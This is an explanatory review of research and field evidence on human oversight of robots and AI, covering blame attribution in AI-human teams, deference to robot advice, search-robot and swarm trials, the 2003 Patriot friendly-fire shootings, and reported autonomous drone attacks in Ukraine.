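In four studies, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked 1,801 people about mistakes made by a two-member team that processed loan applications at a bank. Participants read a story in which a bank employee worked with either another person or an AI system. An audit then found the team responsible for a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending more than people could repay, but the story did not show which member had caused it.

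Participants divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 meant that the employee was entirely responsible. In some studies the employee was somebody else, and in others participants imagined that they were the employee.

| Study | Employee | With a human teammate | With an AI teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 people) | The participant | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| 2 (602 people), serious harm | Someone else | 51.4 | About 65 |
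| 2, minor harm | Someone else | 53.8 | 65.0 |
| 3 (296 people) | The participant | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| 4 (601 people) | Someone else | 55.1 | 64.1 |
| 4 | The participant | 45.3 | 55.6 |

Each time, the employee with an AI teammate received more of the responsibility than the employee with a human teammate, by 7 to about 14 points. Nyilasy and colleagues find it striking that people took responsibility when they could have blamed the machine. The result of their first study is more modest, because people with an AI teammate still gave themselves slightly less than half of the responsibility. People with a human teammate assigned even more of it to their colleague.

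In the second study, participants rated how independently each teammate could act. They rated the AI as less independent than a human colleague, and this difference statistically accounted for a little under half of the shift in responsibility. But they gave these ratings after assigning responsibility, on a similar scale, so someone who had just held the employee responsible might have rated him as more independent to be consistent.

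The scale also let participants divide blame only between the loan officer and the AI, even if they thought the bank or the software company was mainly at fault. If people don't think an AI can be responsible for anything, they will assign some of its share to the only human on the scale. Gall and Stanton describe a study of car accidents in which people held an autonomous car less responsible than a human driver, but blamed its manufacturer and the government more than the driver. With similar choices on the scale, the loan officer might have received less of the blame.

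The studies give good evidence that people divide responsibility differently when one of two teammates is an AI, but much weaker evidence about whom they would blame after a real failure. All of the studies were about bank loans, and the researchers didn't register their plans in advance. If the pattern extends to rescue or war, it would make moral crumple zones more likely.

### How responsible the operator feels

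Even the participants who imagined themselves in the team had never approved a loan, whereas Gall and Stanton's players had just worked with the agent they were judging. After each mission, the players rated on a seven-point scale how far the agent was to blame for the team's errors. They blamed human-looking agents with three stars an average of 0.62 points more than those with one star. For agents that looked like machines, rank made almost no difference.

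The failed check on rank weakens this result too. Gall and Stanton also conclude that people accepted more blame themselves when they worked with a low-ranking, human-looking agent. But both of their questions were only about the agent's blame. A player who gave the agent a low score might have blamed herself, the mission's difficulty, or nobody.

Blame also differs from a feeling of agency, the feeling of making something happen oneself. The eight soldiers in van Diggelen's virtual-reality mission came closer to describing agency when they said they felt less in control of a robot they couldn't see. Holbrook's laboratory experiment also gives a hint about agency. People who reversed a decision about killing to match the robot's answer were no more confident afterwards (48.4 per cent) than they had been in their original answer (48.9 per cent). The researchers didn't ask whether the final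 decision still felt like their own.

Right after each decision to fire, researchers could easily ask the operator how far she felt she had caused what happened, and then ask observers how responsible she was for the same decision. If she felt she had merely passed on the robot's choice while observers held her responsible, an army would have reason to worry even if its targeting was accurate. Soldiers who don't feel that a decision is theirs may take less care over it, though this would also need testing.

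### Remedies

People often propose that operators should decide for themselves before seeing the machine's advice. Holbrook, Horowitz and Kahn, and Tossell all had participants do this, and many still changed their answers. But none of the experiments had a comparison group that saw the advice first. Such a group might have deferred even more, so these results don't show that the precaution is useless.

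Holbrook's experiment also can't show whether a warning reduces deference, because the robot told every participant that it was fallible. Participants still deferred to it a great deal. Horowitz and Kahn tested a form of warning by describing some advisers as still in testing and others as well tested. For AI advice, the well-tested label raised switching by only about 1.7 percentage points. The difference was larger among the West Point cadets, who may have had more practice at asking whether equipment has passed its tests.

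Making the robot less humanlike also had little effect. In Holbrook's online experiment, people changed their answers in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a talking humanoid, 68.9 per cent with a talking machine that had no human shape, and 65.1 per cent with a machine that gave its opinions only in a text box. In the laboratory, participants' decisions did not depend on whether the robot was in the room or on a screen.

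Holbrook and colleagues also suggest that the machine could require a period of deliberation before it gives advice, or give advice only when the person asks. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which measures of this type reduced overreliance when people planned healthy meals. A fire officer doesn't always have time for a forced delay, and if she asked for advice only when she was unsure, she wouldn't get it when she was confident but wrong. Both measures would need testing on urgent decisions before a fire service adopted them.

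Kahn and colleagues cite research which found that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. The same research favoured designs that get people to check the machine's output themselves. None of these experiments randomly assigned people to AI training, so the differences between cadets and civilians, or between people who knew more and less about AI, can't show what effect training would have.

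None of the advisers gave a confidence level for each answer either. A label such as "extensively tested" applies equally to a clear photograph and to one full of smoke. If a robot marked a room as empty with only 60 per cent confidence, a rescuer would know to check it again. But the numbers would have to be accurate, or she would stop checking rooms that the robot had wrongly marked as empty with high confidence.

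An obvious experiment on the loss of attention that Cymek and colleagues found would be to plant a few defects and have the robot leave them unmarked. The robot's first miss would then come early, perhaps in the first 20 pictures instead of after 240, and the researchers could see whether participants kept searching properly. Planted defects would also give a supervisor something better to measure than the time people spent looking.

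## Field trials with real robots

Most of the robots in the experiments so far were simulated or worked indoors for a few minutes. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, studied 16 search missions in which real robots drove through caves and over rocks, ramps and stairs for ten hours in all. In 12 of these missions, they compared robots that an expert directed with robots that the expert had to leave alone.

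### A search competition underground

The missions were modelled on the Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Teams sent robots into unfamiliar tunnels, caves and underground urban spaces to find objects such as ropes, drills, backpacks and mannequins representing survivors. Teams scored a point for each object they identified correctly and located to within five metres. In the 2021 final, held in a cavern in Kentucky, there were 40 hidden objects, and each team could submit only 45 reports in an hour.

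The limit made false alarms a serious problem, and the robots produced a lot of them. Their recognition software had to accept weak evidence to find much in an unfamiliar place. The team from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and its partners therefore had an operator check every detection before reporting it. They tied for the highest score in the final and came second on the tie-break. Robinson and colleagues, most of whom worked at CSIRO, used the same system for their missions.

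### Robots that bid for tasks

The robots map the course as they explore, and each unexplored opening becomes a task. They bid for tasks, and the software gives each one to the robot best placed and equipped for it. Because the robots share their maps, one can explore a side passage that another has left. The robots also create tasks such as driving back towards the base to upload data or returning when a battery is low.

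In "directed autonomy", the operator influences which tasks the robots choose but leaves the driving to them. He can assign a task directly, or mark a region on the map and raise the priority of tasks inside it or of paths that pass through it. Prioritising paths is useful when nobody knows how far a space extends. For example, if he marks the mouth of a tunnel, the robots will favour whatever lies beyond it, even though that area is still unmapped. He can also set a waypoint or steer a robot by hand.

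Robinson and colleagues first examined the records of four one-hour runs in natural caves in Queensland. Operators had steered by hand for less than nine minutes in total. The robots found 14 of 44 objects, and the operators found two more by studying the map. Since the operators had intervened so little, the researchers wondered whether the robots could do the job without them.

### Six pairs of missions

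The field trials consisted of 12 half-hour missions over three days at a test site in Brisbane. Each day the researchers rearranged the course and hid 16 objects. Most missions used two tracked robots and a four-legged Spot robot, and one pair of missions used a second Spot. Only two operators took part, and each had already taken part in about 100 earlier runs. On each day, each operator directed the robots through the course and then watched them search the same course on their own.

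| Course | Operator | Objects found with direction | Objects found without direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | Second | 16 | 13 |
| 2 | First | 14 | 7 |
| 2 | Second | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | First | 15 | 14 |
| 3 | Second | 16 | 16 |
| Total, out of 96 | | 90 | 79 |

The paper's text gives 81 for the missions without direction, but this includes two objects that the operator reported after time had run out.

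In these missions, which the paper calls full robot autonomy, the operator still checked every detection and decided whether to submit it, though he wasn't allowed to correct a wrong label or location. People had also placed the radio relays beforehand, because the software couldn't decide where to drop them, and a safety worker followed each robot. The experiment therefore measures what a team gains when a person directs the search in addition to checking what the robots find. It doesn't show how the robots would have done without someone to filter out their false alarms.

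### One narrow passage

Seven of the 11 extra objects came from one pair of missions. On the second course, an obstacle left only a narrow passage into one section. Without direction, the robots found six objects in the first 12.5 minutes but only one more in the rest of the half hour. One robot got through a narrow gap, but the software generated no new task on the other side, so the robot didn't continue. The operator thought a short push by hand or a couple of waypoints would have been enough. The team also lost one robot for about seven minutes after it got caught in temporary fencing and a safety worker stopped it.

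Without this pair, the totals would be 76 and 72 out of 80. Three of the six pairs were ties, and the directed team found more in the other three. If direction made no difference, three untied pairs would all favour the same side one time in four. Luck also seems to have mattered a great deal, since the undirected robots found 14 objects in the other pair on that course, twice as many as in the first.

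The bad mission still matters, because an operator who adds little in most missions but gets the robots past an obstacle in one may be well worth having, particularly if there are people behind the obstacle. Six pairs are far too few to show how often this happens, so the average gain of nearly two objects per mission could be very different elsewhere.

Robots with equal scores could also differ in speed. In the first pair, the directed robots detected their fifteenth object after 18.5 minutes, while the undirected ones took just over 27. In the last pair, the undirected robots found all 16 objects about four minutes sooner than the directed ones.

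Over all six pairs, the robots travelled 9,455 metres with direction and 8,324 without, a difference of about 14 per cent. They covered 17,714 square metres of ground with direction and 15,937 without, a difference of about 11 per cent. The paper gives slightly lower percentages because it divides each difference by the average of the two totals.

### Slower checking

Directing the robots left the operators less time to look at what the robots had found. On average, they opened a picture 1 minute 43 seconds after a robot detected an object, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they couldn't direct the robots. They then took another 1 minute 41 seconds to report the object, compared with 31 seconds.

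In the first mission, a directed robot detected the survivor mannequin after 43 seconds, but the operator didn't open the picture of it until almost 11 minutes had passed, and he reported it after nearly 14. In the undirected mission that followed, a robot took more than four minutes to detect the same mannequin, but the operator reported it after less than eight. This pair was an extreme case. In the other five pairs of missions, the operators opened the picture slightly sooner, on average, when they directed the robots.

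The order of the missions may explain part of the delay. In the undirected missions, the operator had already seen the same objects on the same course, so he would have recognised them more easily. The operators also weren't trying to report quickly, because a find scored the same at any time before the end of the mission. A rescue crew would have reason to open a picture of a possible survivor first.

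Still, both operators rated directing the robots as significantly more demanding, mentally and physically, than watching them. Robinson and colleagues suggest giving an operator fewer robots, or having the operator direct them less in order to respond faster. A team with enough people could also have a second person check the pictures, but the researchers didn't test this.

### Two safety events against three

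Robinson and colleagues counted two safety events in the directed missions and three in the undirected ones. In one directed mission a robot fell into a ditch, and in one undirected mission a robot fell and another caught on equipment. The researchers report one event per 563 minutes of robot time with direction and one per 371 minutes without, so the event rate was 34 per cent lower with direction.

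Both figures seem about twice as high as they should be. Six half-hour missions with three or four robots come to about 570 robot-minutes, which would mean one event per 285 and 190 robot-minutes. The percentage would stay the same, but it is based on five events, and one more fall in a directed mission would have removed the difference.

The safety workers may also have changed how the operators behaved. One operator said he didn't concentrate much on the robots' safety because he knew other people were watching them. Operators searching a collapsed building wouldn't have safety workers walking behind each robot with a stop button.

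### Learning to leave robots alone

Despite their experience, both operators said in interviews that watching the undirected missions had raised their opinion of the robots. One had expected the robots to run out of time because of the route they chose, but they covered the area quickly. He concluded that he should "just leave them be, unless there's a clear-cut reason why you should intervene".

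An operator can do harm by intervening. In an earlier cave run, operators who lacked confidence in the robots took over the steering and rolled them, which damaged the hardware. One operator admitted that he had wanted to intervene more on a day when trouble with the robots had put him in a bad mood. Some interventions may therefore have depended as much on the operator's confidence or mood as on how the robots were performing.

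It is less clear that the operators' trust became better calibrated. The robots did well in most of the missions the operators watched, at a familiar site with safety workers close by. Leaving the robots alone might be a mistake in a building full of narrow gaps. The researchers also recorded only what the operators said they would do, and didn't test whether they intervened less in later missions.

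To know when to step in, operators needed to recognise when a robot was no longer useful, and they couldn't always do this. One said he didn't know a robot had a motor fault until he noticed it hadn't moved. A robot could also waste time outdoors because its software, designed for tunnels, treated open ground as a huge unexplored space. An alert when a robot had moved very little for two minutes might have been more useful than another camera view.

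Giving up control had a mixed effect on how the operators felt. One found watching less stressful because he didn't have to worry about bad decisions, but he was frustrated that he wasn't allowed to help the robots.

### One commander and a swarm

DARPA's OFFSET programme tested much larger groups of robots in mock towns used for army training. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* They report on a team led by the defence contractor Raytheon BBN at the programme's last exercise, held in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, a US Army base.

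The commander stood in a building with no view of the vehicles and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a 3D model of the town. Small drones and wheeled robots searched the streets and buildings for printed square codes, which represented clues, civilians, enemies and explosive devices. Some codes could disable a nearby vehicle by Bluetooth.

The 100+ figure in Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* depends on counting simulated vehicles. During the main days of measurement, a single commander had between 81 and 93 real vehicles, plus between 30 and 125 simulated ones on the same display. Not all of them were moving at once. On the day invited visitors watched, the commander had 91 real vehicles and deployed 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. The team set out 140 real vehicles for its largest session, which two commanders shared.

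### What the commander decided

The commander rarely gave orders to one vehicle at a time. He could choose a "tactic", such as surveying a building, and let the software choose the vehicles.

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| The phases of the mission | The team, before the mission |
| When to start each phase | The commander |
| Which building to survey | The plan or the commander |
| Which vehicles to send | The software, unless the commander chose them |
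| Routes and avoiding obstacles | The vehicles |
| Replacing a drone with a low battery | The software and vehicles |
| Responding to a printed code | The vehicle, using a fixed list of responses |
| Freeing a blocked vehicle | The vehicle, then the commander if it stayed blocked |

The vehicles read printed codes to learn whether they had found a civilian or an enemy, which is often the hardest thing to establish in a real town. The exercise could therefore show whether a person can send many vehicles to useful places, but not whether that person would notice a vehicle about to attack a civilian it had mistaken for a fighter.

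The phrase "a single human" also leaves out much of the team. A team leader sometimes told the commander which tactics to use, and other people changed batteries, watched for danger and revived disabled drones with a handheld device. Another OFFSET team divided its people into five roles. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a commander, who set objectives and changed the plan but did not command the swarm directly, and a separate swarm operator. Adams and colleagues have good evidence that one person can issue the commands for a large swarm, but not that one person can run the swarm without help.

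### Measuring the commander's workload

Adams and colleagues collected data from two commanders in 12 sessions. A chest strap measured heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter measured noise. Every five seconds, software trained on an earlier laboratory task combined the measurements into a workload score. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as underload.

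Of 12,181 usable scores, 377 (3.1 per cent, though the paper prints 3.2) were in the overload range and none were in the underload range. Overload was more frequent at particular times, reaching 16 per cent of scores while the visitors were watching. The commander normally waited for vehicles to launch and sort out their own blockages. With visitors watching, he gave new orders earlier to get the swarm moving, and his workload rose.

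The longest period of overload, just over four minutes, came on a windy day when the radio network kept failing. The team had switched to a swarm of only 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander was trying to issue commands while the system still wasn't working properly. This suggests that a commander's workload may depend more on the number of problems than on the number of vehicles.

The figure of 3.1 per cent is only a rough estimate. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers couldn't measure visual workload and instead used an average value from a model of a different task. Adams and colleagues expect vision to contribute heavily to a swarm commander's workload. If visual workload rose sharply at busy moments, the scores would have been too low just when overload was most likely. But stress can also raise heart rate, which probably made some scores too high. The noise meter also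 failed for long periods, and the researchers filled the gaps with simulated values.

Both commanders had helped to develop the system and used it for several hours a week, so they could deal with faults that a newly trained soldier couldn't have handled. For example, one of them restored a missing part of the display during a session. The researchers didn't have the same commanders run similar missions with 20 or 50 vehicles, so they couldn't measure how workload or success changed with the size of the swarm.

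### The same task in real and virtual buildings

Much of the evidence about human-robot teams comes from simulations because field trials are expensive. In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming*, Dallas, Getachew and colleagues (2026) tested whether people behave the same way in both. Fourteen people did a security job in two university buildings, and another 14 did it in an on-screen simulation of the same buildings.

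Each participant had to keep the servers in two rooms from overheating and protect them from "hackers", who needed 30 seconds at a keyboard to take over a server. A robot patrolled each room and sent an alert when it detected a hacker. Participants could watch the robots' video from a monitoring room, but had to walk to a server room to stop a hacker. The researchers set each virtual participant's walking speed to the speed they had measured for that person beforehand. Everyone did three 15-minute trials.

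In the last trial, scores for keeping hackers out averaged 0.88 in the real buildings and 0.91 in the virtual ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Trust and situation awareness didn't differ significantly either. Overall workload in that trial was higher in the real buildings (70 out of 100, against 58), but the difference over all three trials was not significant. The real task was more physically demanding and the virtual one more mentally demanding.

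Participants in the real buildings said they mostly stayed in the monitoring room and went out when they had to. In the virtual buildings, more people said they patrolled and tried to predict where the next hacker would appear. People who worked with the real robots tended to describe them as limited tools, and one called them "glorified security cameras". People in the simulation more often described the robots as assistants or teammates, and said they were more willing to trust them with sensitive information.

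Dallas and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that a simulation is a good substitute for measuring performance and general human factors. With 14 people in each group, the study would usually miss a difference smaller than about one standard deviation, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the groups' results were the same. The evidence on strategies is also uncertain, because the researchers who sorted the participants' comments knew which group each person had been in.

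If the differences in strategy are real, they matter most for findings about how people use robots. Walking down a real corridor is tiring, so people have a reason to stay in the monitoring room and rely on the robots' video. In the simulation, walking took time but no effort, although several people complained that it felt too slow. A designer who tested only the simulation might build an interface for guards on patrol, then find that real guards mostly stay in the monitoring room.

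The problem may be smaller for a drone operator, who sits at a screen whether the drone is real or simulated. But a simulation would still lack the faults that occupied people in the field trials unless someone programmed them in. Chiou and colleagues' driving experiments are also a reason for caution. Their software for taking control looked more useful in a simulated maze than on a real robot, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

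The studies also suggest that people's attitudes to robots need testing outside simulations. If people are more willing to call a robot a teammate when it exists only on a screen, simulator studies could overstate how readily soldiers or rescuers will accept one. The size of the difference is unclear because Dallas and colleagues did not report how many people in each group used such terms.

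## Robots in use in wars and disasters

Researchers could plan the field trials and record what happened, but in a war or a disaster the evidence may be an inquiry, some wreckage or a single interview. Such a case can show that a failure is possible, and sometimes how it happened, but not how often such failures happen, because nobody holds an inquiry when a crew correctly holds its fire. It also rarely shows what would have happened otherwise.

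The reliability of a claim depends heavily on who makes it. An official inquiry may have flight recorders and witnesses, but the organisation running it may share the blame. A press report depends on the people who talked to the reporter. A manufacturer or an army at war may be telling the truth, but it usually benefits when people believe it.

### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that fires missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three men.

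Hawley (2017) describes Patriot's two operating modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley is a US Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, and the Army asked his laboratory to study the shootings.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) is the official British account of the first shooting. The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait at night and had just begun to descend. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar, was coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft are meant to answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about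 one minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

The inquiry found that several checks had failed together. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to cover many types from around the world, so a descending jet could match them. The Tornado's reply equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that its crew couldn't see. The battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew spoke to headquarters through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor, but the term refers to the battery's isolation from headquarters, not the autonomy of its software.

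The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The investigators thought that if this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They had enough data to say what a different decision might have led to, which is rare. The crew couldn't have known that the classification would change, and if it had been right, waiting could have killed them.

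US Central Command's investigation found that the crew that shot down the Tornado jet had followed existing procedures and hadn't been negligent, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). A crew can shoot down a friendly aircraft even when it follows every rule, if the rules are bad.

Hawley treats both shootings as results of relying on automatic mode, while the British inquiry describes a crew that decided to launch, so it is unclear whether the Patriot crew authorised the shot at the Tornado or failed to stop it. Either way, they could have prevented it but had almost no grounds for refusing. "Automation bias" doesn't seem quite the right name for this, because most of the evidence that could have contradicted the machine never reached them.

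### A safeguard that fired the missile

After Patriot shot down a Tornado jet, commanders wanted a second look at targets before it fired again. Hawley says units left the software in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for a shot, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. With no missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker found the F-18. The Register (2004) identifies the pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk.

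The person whose order caused this shot had not decided to shoot. The procedure probably gave people more control than before on most days, but it depended on the director keeping track of a setting in another unit while a missile seemed to be on its way.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thinks this was unfair and calls it hindsight bias. He doubts that the crew knew they had engaged an F-18. The case looks a lot like a moral crumple zone, although the Army inquiry also criticised Patriot training for relying on "rote drills".

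Hawley traces the problem to the origin of the automatic mode. A contractor's engineer told him that its logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where it is easier to mistake one object for another. The Army first advised crews not to use the automatic mode, but changed its guidance after they used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. It then reduced its crews' training and experience. In 2004 one of its generals asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated.

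Hawley had warned about this in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he has some reason to see the shootings as proof that he was right. But the British inquiry also found that training and trust in the system contributed, which makes his explanation more convincing.

He counts the two friendly aircraft among 11 engagements, so 18 per cent of the engagements hit friendly aircraft. This figure doesn't show how often a crew would shoot at a friendly aircraft it detected. Calculating that would require a count of all the aircraft that crews saw and left alone.

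After the second shooting, the US Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. This protected friendly pilots, but Hawley says that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a battery to ask permission. Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles, so the new rule's effect on missile defence is unknown.

### Why Ukrainian drones take over some decisions

Jamming and the deaths of operators call for different remedies, though people often cite them together as reasons for autonomous drones in Ukraine. Unless a drone is controlled through a fibre-optic cable, jamming can cut its link, and it then has to finish the attack by itself. If the enemy is killing operators, an army can move them further away and still have them control the drones.

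According to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in one week while Russia's Rubicon drone unit was attacking behind the front. Wounded soldiers may wait one to three days for evacuation. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, wanted operators to be able to fly drones from anywhere in the country, with full autonomy as the final goal. Moving operators away from the front can also add to the pressure for autonomy, because an operator 300 kilometres away is safer but depends on a longer link.

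According to The Cipher Brief, Ukrainian officials said that armed ground robots had held frontline positions for 45 days in a row in late 2025. Operators controlled the robots from safe locations, and the robots needed reloading every 48 hours. This is a claim by one side in a war, and its importance depends on how often Russian troops attacked the positions and how many robots Ukraine lost. Even if it is accurate, it is evidence of what an army can do with remote control, because people still made the decisions for the robots that replaced soldiers at the front.

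In the air, drones more often take over the end of an attack. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a New York Times report, calls this the "last mile", in which a pilot selects the target and software steers the drone into it. In 24 Kanal's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* (roughly, "An autonomous Ukrainian drone secretly destroyed Russian soldiers"), a Ukrainian major says his regiment's drones can lock on to a target, track it and fly the last metres, but don't select and attack targets without an operator.

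It is less clear how much Ukraine delegates when it shoots down Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia sends at its cities. *Ukraine Scales Up Autonomous Drones That Intercept Shaheds* (Zavadska, 2026) describes a system that automates 95 per cent of the interception process. A person might still make the whole decision to attack, or might only launch the drone. The Cipher Brief describes another interceptor, Octopus, as designed to work without approval for each attack. But according to 24 Kanal, a drone-maker who is developing automatic interception told journalists that Ukrainian rules still require a person to confirm the final attack. These two accounts could differ because one describes what a drone is able to do and the other describes what its users may legally let it do.

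### Ten drones without a link

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist reported that fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers in battle for the first time. Crooks and Liars' *Ukraine Reveals Fully-Autonomous Drones Have Killed Their First Russians* (2026) quotes the article at length. The claim came from drone-maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who said he had supplied the technology for a single test two years earlier. Ten small drones flew three to five kilometres towards the front line in about ten minutes and then switched to "Terminator mode", in which software searched for targets and attacked them.

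Some later accounts suggest that the drones lost their link and carried on. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* says they were "cut off" from it. Kokhanovskyy, however, said there was no connection to the drones at all, no video, and that everything they saw would be killed. This matters for responsibility because, by his account, whoever launched the drones chose in advance to give up control rather than losing it to jamming.

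Much of the story remains unconfirmed. Kokhanovskyy, who sells drones, made the claim at a press event in Ukraine's London embassy. Watson's *Ukraine*, from a Swiss news site, says that nobody can check it independently and that there is no video. OKO.press' *(Mroczna) przyszłość już tu jest* (2026), a Polish report, adds that Kokhanovskyy wasn't at the test and that Ukraine's defence and foreign ministries didn't answer questions about it.

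The claim that the drones killed soldiers is also an inference. Ordinary piloted drones flew over the area afterwards and found what Kokhanovskyy called "a couple of soldiers, one truck". 24 Kanal places the test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar during a Ukrainian counter-attack, so artillery, mines or other drones could have killed the same soldiers. The test probably took place, since a manufacturer would gain little from inventing a trial that went no further. The ten drones could plausibly have killed the soldiers, but the evidence is weak. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) also treats the report as unconfirmed.

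If the account is accurate, people decided when and where to attack, and the drones selected the targets. A commander might call this prior control, like a crew's use of the Goalkeeper gun in open water. But a front line has wounded soldiers, medics and people trying to surrender, and a drone that attacks everything it sees would attack them too. The drones could also have flown off course and attacked Ukrainians, and nobody could have called them back without a link.

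### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

The second case has much better physical evidence. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone hit a wall near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Kramer's report relies on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. They say Russian operators programmed the drone to fly to that gas station, where it chose its exact target itself, most likely propane tanks.

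The drone carried a small Nvidia computer and had no antenna. The computer's contents weren't encrypted, so investigators could read the terrain images the drone used to navigate and the code listing the objects it was trained to attack. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* adds that air-defence officials detected no radio traffic from the group of about six drones. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its Jetson Orin model.

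This is good evidence that nobody was flying the drone at the end. However, Nvidia confirmed only the hardware, and everything about the software comes from Ukrainian officials and the experts who examined the wreckage, in the middle of a war. The findings fit earlier ones. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that another Russian drone, the V2U, also lacked the parts an operator would need to control it. That conclusion also relies on Ukrainian analysis, so it isn't fully independent support.

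The part that the drone's choice of target played in the deaths is less clear. The drone never reached the propane tanks. According to Tom's Hardware, it failed to clear an apartment building on its approach and exploded near people sheltering below. The immediate cause was bad flying, which can also happen with a pilot, although the headline of Ruberry (2026), *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, presents the deaths as the work of a fully autonomous machine. The software didn't mistake a student for a soldier, and no evidence shows that it had picked out a tank before it crashed.

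People had also chosen to send an armed drone to a civilian gas station. A video link would have let an operator see people there and call off the attack, but it would have helped only if the operator wanted to spare them. Local officials say Russia has been aiming at pumps and propane tanks on purpose in these tests.

### When approval loses its content

In both of these cases people gave up the final choice openly. They can also keep it on paper and lose it in practice, like the officer who had twenty seconds for each target. The average time available is easy to calculate:

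Seconds per target = reviewers × 3,600 / targets per hour

Suppose software flags 600 possible targets an hour and ten people review them, so each target gets 60 seconds. If it takes 20 seconds to open the file and record a decision, the reviewer has 40 seconds to look at the evidence. If the software flags 1,200 targets an hour instead, each gets 30 seconds, and the time to look at the evidence falls by three-quarters, to 10 seconds.

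The Cipher Brief says that Avengers, a Ukrainian system that searches drone and camera video, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, and it asks when human validation becomes a fiction. Spread evenly over the week, 12,000 is about 71 an hour. Six people on duty at all times could give each one five minutes. That is a lot of staff, but not an impossible number for an army. The bigger problem is that targets don't arrive evenly. If half of a day's share came in during a two-hour attack, the same six people would have about 50 seconds for each. (These staffing figures are invented. Many of the 12,000 are presumably duplicates or things nobody plans to attack, and Ukrainian officials say that people still validate targets.)

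The level of autonomy determines what happens to targets that nobody has time to review. If the machine needs approval to attack, an overloaded reviewer can let targets pass, and the army loses some opportunities. If it attacks unless somebody objects, it will attack the unreviewed targets too. An approval rule therefore protects against overload, but only while reviewers feel free to leave work undone. A commander could remove that protection, without changing the rule, by counting strikes per shift.

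OKO.press reports that Israeli officers in Gaza often had only seconds to approve or reject the people and places that software proposed as targets. This account is second-hand and doesn't show what the officers already knew when a proposal appeared.

Homeland Security Newswire reports that US Central Command claimed its forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 Iran campaign, and adds that AI-assisted systems helped them reach this pace. Dividing 24 hours by 1,000 wouldn't show how long people spent reviewing each target. Planners may have studied many of the targets for months, several teams may have worked at once, and the number of targets struck isn't the number reviewed that day.

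An army can deal with a large volume of targets by adding reviewers or flagging fewer targets, but neither helps when a decision is urgent. More people in the Patriot crew's shelter would still have had only one minute. The Cipher Brief argues that when many drones attack at once, waiting for approval of each interception could lead to more deaths than letting the interceptor act under rules set in advance. Hawley, though critical of Patriot, agrees that people can't keep up with a mass missile attack. The argument works best when only enemy drones are in the air, and is weaker when friendly aircraft share the airspace, as they did in 2003 when Patriot killed two pilots and a navigator.

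### Robots in disasters

At the World Trade Center in September 2001, rescue teams sent small tracked robots into gaps in the rubble that were too narrow or too hot for people. Operators steered them using video from the robots, and many trailed a cable that carried power, pictures and commands. The robots found no survivors. They had almost no autonomy in the modern sense, so we can't tell from this deployment whether more would have helped.

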